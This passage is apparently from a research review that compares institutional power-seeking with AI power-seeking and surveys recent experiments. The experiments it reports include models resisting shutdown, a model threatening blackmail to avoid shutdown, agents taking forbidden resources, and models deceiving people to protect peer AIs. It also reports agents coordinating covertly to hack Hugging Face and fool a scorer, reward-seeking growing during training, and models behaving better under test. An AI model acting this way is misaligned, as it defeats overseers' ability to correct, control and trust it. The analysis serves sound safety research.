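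Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can't do better, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the convergence argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of getting that much power. It may predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for it and trying to get it is dangerous.

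Suppose complete control would be worth 100 to an agent, carrying on as it is would be worth 60, and a failed attempt to take control would leave it with nothing. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If carrying on is worth only 5, any chance above 5% is enough. A company with a one-in-a-million chance shouldn't try in either case. Grace similarly says that taking over the universe might help her find romance, but would be an extremely inefficient way to do it.

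Institutions that hold back from seeking total power might not want it, or they might want it but have no realistic chance of getting it. Both explanations predict that an ordinary company or a small state will stay within its limits, so studying more of them wouldn't tell us which is right. To tell them apart, we would need an institution that could have taken almost everything at little risk. The United States came closest when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it had too few bombs to be confident of dominating the world. We therefore have almost no evidence about how an institution would behave in that position, which is the one that matters most for AI.

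### Human members and divided aims

We can't settle this directly from the record, but we can ask why institutions have held back and whether the same reasons would apply to AI. At least five features restrain them: human members, divided aims, rivals, law and slow growth.

People inside an institution can refuse to carry out its plans. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. By several accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system signaled that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm.

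An AI system would not contain people who could object in this way. Until machines could do the work, it would need people to supply its electricity and repair its hardware, which would give them some control over it. It might also pick up human scruples from its training. Grace thinks this is plausible, because AI systems make only small errors in many of the things they learn from examples. Image generators, for instance, almost never leave the nose off a face.

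But the comparison with faces has a weakness. An image generator only has to produce more of what it has seen, while people want advanced AI to do things nobody has done before. They will have to judge the results, and may reward a system for work that only looks good. For example, a system that hides a fault by tampering with the sensors could get the same reward as one that fixes it.

Institutions could lose this restraint too if they replace their staff with AI. At present a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. With AI systems that always obeyed, the president would need far fewer people.

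An institution's members want different things and often get in each other's way, which restrains the institution even when nobody refuses an order. AI systems may also have mixed goals. In a discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter saw no strong reason why reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, should produce goals much tidier than a person's. But some systems trained this way do pursue only a single score, at least in simple games.

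Grace describes a middle possibility, in which an AI system behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. The system makes plans and forecasts but doesn't look for ways to control the world, because that isn't part of the behaviour it has learned. In 2022 she also thought most demand might be for systems that don't act on the world at all. Since then, companies have widely deployed AI agents that carry out long tasks, so a future without goal-directed AI now looks less likely.

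Rory Svarc (2025) suggests in *Defending Alignment* that more capable agents often have more varied goals, which might include deferring to people or avoiding violence. This would protect people only if concern for them were among those goals and carried enough weight. Varied goals also wouldn't necessarily divide AI systems. A company's employees disagree because their aims differ, but a thousand copies of one AI system would probably share the same mix of goals and could still work together closely.

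### Rivals

Svarc uses the example of states to argue that conflicting goals needn't lead to destruction. States put their own citizens first, plan for the long term and often come into conflict, but they don't usually wipe one another out. He adds that AI systems could want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity to get it.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Svarc was criticising, have some sympathy for this but doubt that it carries over to AI. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only if each side can do serious damage to the other. People may have no way to deter vastly more powerful AI systems. The three philosophers are also considering thousands of years, and they think states themselves might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction in that time.

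AI systems might instead deter one another. Cappelen and colleagues compare a world with one superintelligent AI to a world with many. Suppose each system has a 50% chance of sharing human values. A single system would give people an even chance of getting all of the world's resources or none. If there are many, about half will share human values, and if they all bargain peacefully, people might end up with about half of the resources. Most people would prefer a safe half to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

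But the systems might fight instead of bargaining. Those that don't share human values might be able to destroy humanity easily even if the others opposed them. The well-behaved systems might also be less capable, if making them safe reduces their performance. Cappelen and colleagues therefore don't know which world would be safer.

A further problem is that AI systems that kept one another in check might still agree to take what people have. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares superintelligent AI with the European states that divided up Africa in the late nineteenth century. Those states were rivals of roughly equal strength, and they negotiated borders partly to avoid fighting one another. These negotiations did little to protect Africans, who were not represented at the Berlin conference of 1884–85 and had lost control of about 90% of the continent by 1914.

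The European states wanted land and labour and often cared little about the people living there, so the comparison assumes the kind of goals that Svarc questions. It is still more informative than restraint between equals, because it shows how institutions behaved when they had a large advantage. Even the people within those institutions didn't stop them, though some protested.

### Law

Law restrains companies because they need courts to enforce their contracts and banks to hold their money, and because their directors can go to prison. An AI system can't go to prison, and it may not own anything that a court could take.

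*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to change this by giving AI agents their own kind of company, called an A-corp. The authorities could then see what an agent owned and, if its goals proved harmful, confiscate its assets and dissolve the A-corp. Harmful agents would want resources anyway, but a legal way to get them would make hidden ways less attractive. Agents that did well under the law would also have a reason to defend it against others.

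The authorities would need to stay strong enough to enforce these penalties. Suppose an agent owns assets worth 40 and could gain 100 by breaking the law. Even if it is sure to be detected, confiscating its assets won't deter it unless the authorities can also take back the gain. An agent might therefore obey for years and stop when it becomes powerful enough. Owning property would help it reach that point sooner. Grace points out that AI systems without wages, property or votes find it harder to gain power, since the proceeds of their work go to their owners.

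AI could also make the law stronger or weaker. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and expects their abilities to both support and undermine legal institutions. For example, a regulator could use AI to read every contract a company signs. The company could also use AI to find loopholes, so the law will restrain AI only if the people who enforce it keep up.

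### Slow growth

Institutions usually grow slowly because they have to hire and train people, construct buildings and win customers. Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and took more than thirty years to reach a million employees, which gave competitors, unions and governments time to respond.

AI systems could grow much faster than institutions, because a new copy needs no training of its own. An institution that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become 100 times as large. If the amount of work that AI systems could do doubled every two months, it would increase a hundredfold in just over a year.

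Grace doubts that growth will be that fast. AI can help to build better AI, but technology has always helped to improve technology, and such feedback can be slow. She also thinks that people owe most of their power to knowledge they have built up and shared, rather than to individual intelligence. The project that built the first atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI system somewhat cleverer than a person would likewise have much less power than a whole society.

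This is a good reason not to expect one slightly superhuman system to take over the world. It is less reassuring about millions of copies that can share what they learn, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at coordinating and absorbing information. But computer chips and power stations take years to build, so physical limits may slow growth even if software doesn't.

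The speed of growth also affects how well the other restraints work. Employees, rivals and courts need time to notice a problem and agree on a response. The British Parliament ended the East India Company's rule about a century after the company conquered Bengal. If an AI system could gain that much power in a year, a response that slow would come too late.

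## What AI systems have done in comparable situations

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes. Since then, researchers have run many experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. In July 2026, a large group of agents broke into another company's computers. We can now compare what AI systems and institutions have done, whatever the limits of that comparison.

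### Staying on or finishing the task?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The model could accept the shutdown and leave its work unfinished, or interfere and carry on. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction.

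Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that no model had to do serious harm to keep running.

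Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance, even an attempt to save work first. By this measure the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when the researchers instructed it in advance to allow a shutdown. When they also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied every time, even when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

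In another version, the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and again it always complied. This resembles Freedom to Marry closing after it won. By then C (what the goal gains if the agent continues) was zero for the model, so the closure test predicts no resistance. The clearer instructions worked similarly, by making obedience to the shutdown part of the goal. Both results fit the mission explanation, with the task in place of the mission, and are hard to reconcile with a strong urge to survive.

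Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted shutdown mainly to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. They found more resistance when models were told they would never run again. That could be a sign of a survival motive, but a permanent shutdown also prevents the model from coming back later to finish the task.

People still disagree about how worrying it is when a model resists shutdown only to finish its task. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one of its researchers distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher saw evidence only for the narrow kind. A critic replied that the narrow kind is enough for the argument, because staying on helps with almost any task and developers can't write an exception for every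 harmful shortcut. The critic seems right about the argument, since Bostrom never relied on an urge to survive. But in these experiments, models nearly always followed a clear instruction even when they had a reason to stay on.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that a model in this scenario could protect its goal only by doing harm, and that models sometimes said they were acting in the organisation's interests. We can't tell from such a test whether a model was acting to preserve itself or to solve the problem that the scenario seemed to pose.

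### Tests on ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of ordinary programming work and asked seven models to respond. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. In 63,000 tests, the models overall failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The rate stayed at or below 0.3% on every set for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but reached 11.7% on one set for the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B.

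In all three sets, models were most likely to stop when the message said the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. In sessions recorded from real developers, models ignored this message 0.3% of the time and a plain order to stop 2.7% of the time. The mission explanation predicts this, because cancelling a task removes the reason to continue. But the source of the order also mattered, since models ignored an emergency halt from a "human overseer" only 0.4% of the time.

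Many of the failures involved disputes about authority. On one set of tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of the cases where they didn't comply. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking the request, Fable 5's failure rate on those tasks rose from 0% to 23%. The United States Institute of Peace likewise locked its doors against people whose authority it disputed. Suspicion can also be useful. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in files, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one. A model may therefore refuse to stop for reasons unrelated to survival.

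Institutions often seek more money than they need, and AI agents may likewise take more than their tasks require. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office tasks with an approved procedure and a shortcut, which was usually forbidden. The shortcuts included taking another team's computing credits and disabling a shutdown control. Models took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases.

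Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less often if it didn't help with the task. Describing the stakes as critical or existential made almost no difference. So the models responded to what the task required, as the mission explanation predicts. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Neither took more than the task required, unlike the oil companies that kept spending after they ran out of good projects.

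In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked specifically for behaviour that went beyond the task. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and estimated that the models sought power in 0% to about 5.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and sometimes invented work for itself. Scores averaged about 0.9% for acquiring resources and 0.3% for self-preservation.

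Azarm and colleagues also threatened to terminate models that passed fewer than 70% of their tests. This didn't increase power-seeking overall, but when Claude Opus 4.6's score stood at 69%, it went back to fix tasks it had failed and openly gave the threshold as its reason. This resembles an agency improving its services because politicians are thinking of closing it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

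In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal prototype that it did not intend to release.

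Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked and fool it. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or login details and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

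The agents' main motive suggests that they wanted access and information to improve their scores, not power for its own sake. This fits the mission explanation if we treat a passing score as the final goal, although OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill. It is also a clear case of convergence, since agents with many different tasks all tried to learn about the scorer, which would help with any of them. It is weaker evidence for the resource-acquisition prediction. The agents took far more than OpenAI allowed, but they may have needed it to pass tests they couldn't pass honestly.

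The agents did not put their own survival first either. Some risked ending their own runs by doing experiments to gather information for the others. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little budget left, and sometimes told them they had already lost their chance of a good score. For such an agent, C was close to zero, so the closure test predicts the sacrifice if the agent's goal included the group's success. The agent that founded the main message board also passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, much as a small charity might hand its assets to a richer one.

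It is less clear why the agents cared about the group. METR found that they expected the shared research to be useful, and that they also had a general inclination to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. The few that stayed out did not stop the rest, whereas the cases of Stanislav Petrov and Vasily Arkhipov show that one person's judgment can sometimes stop an institution.

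These conclusions rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal their real motives. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, examined about a week of activity and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

### Is there anything like a staff interest?

The staff explanation has no clear counterpart in AI, because an AI agent has no pay to lose or next job to find. The nearest equivalent would be an agent preferring that it or other AI systems stay in use, regardless of the task.

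*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for such a preference. A model compares an AI system already in use with a replacement that performs better and decides whether to switch, once in the role of the current system and once as the replacement. If it judges only on performance, it should give the same answer both times. We could test a charity's director the same way, by asking her to judge a merger first as head of the charity that would close and then as head of the one that would take over.

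There is also some evidence that models protect each other. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) reports that researchers at two Californian universities found models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, deceiving people to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems. Nobody had told the models to do this. This looks a little like employees defending their colleagues' jobs, but the models may have judged the other systems' work useful, or may have imitated human loyalty learned from text.

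### Selection during training

Selection has a much closer counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more common. A trait can spread this way without anyone planning it, as with the charities that happened to fight closure.

Suppose a model tries to work out what the grader wants in half of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. If each type's share of the next round is proportional to its successes in the current one, the share of attempts that try to work out what the grader wants rises from 50% to 60% after one round and 98% after ten. Biologists use the Price equation to describe such changes. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.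 In the first round, this is 0.05 divided by 0.5, or 10 percentage points.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to AI training. In a simple simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait that tended to accompany high quality also became more common. If well-funded charities also happened to be secretive, secrecy could spread in the same way.

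The parallel between institutional selection and AI training is limited. Selection removes some institutions and leaves the others as they were, while training changes the model itself. Training also selects for reward rather than survival, so a model should learn to resist shutdown only if resistance helps it earn reward or accompanies something that does. That could happen if an interrupted task earns no reward. But developers choose the rewards and can reward a model for stopping when told.

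Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers wanted or what the grader rewarded, which is impossible to tell when the two agree. So they trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set described the reverse.

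The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the course of training.

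OpenAI didn't intend for models to seek the grader's approval, and the tendency grew during training, so selection is the natural explanation. But a model might seek that approval as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its goals. That would be closer to the mission explanation, and Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Training on many types of task may strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants can earn reward on all of them, unlike a trick that works only in chess. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. The general assets Wallander describes, which helped NATO outlast its first purpose, had a similar advantage.

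This suggests a second route to convergent behaviour. In Bostrom's account, an agent seeks something because it sees that having it would help with its goal. Selection can favour the same behaviour because it has helped with many tasks before. This may be why the Hugging Face agents focused so much on their scorer, but METR did not investigate how training had shaped them.

### More capable systems

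Low rates of resistance today may not last. Like an institution, a model may hold back only because it is unlikely to succeed, and the abilities of AI systems are changing much faster than those of institutions. Biyani and colleagues also tested only how models responded after a request arrived. A more capable agent might persuade its operator never to send one, and would then pass the test. The models they tested were also pursuing goals that people had just given them, and goals acquired in training might produce more resistance.

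Rare behaviour matters more as people use more agents. If a model complies with shutdown in all of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. Tests of single agents also miss what groups can do. On the message board, agents did things that METR thinks even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

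Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Biyani and colleagues used other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 95% for one set of standard programming tasks, about 98% for the other, and 79% for the sessions with real developers. If training teaches models to please graders, this problem will be hard to remove, because a model optimised only to please its grader will behave well in any test where it predicts the grader will reward good behaviour.
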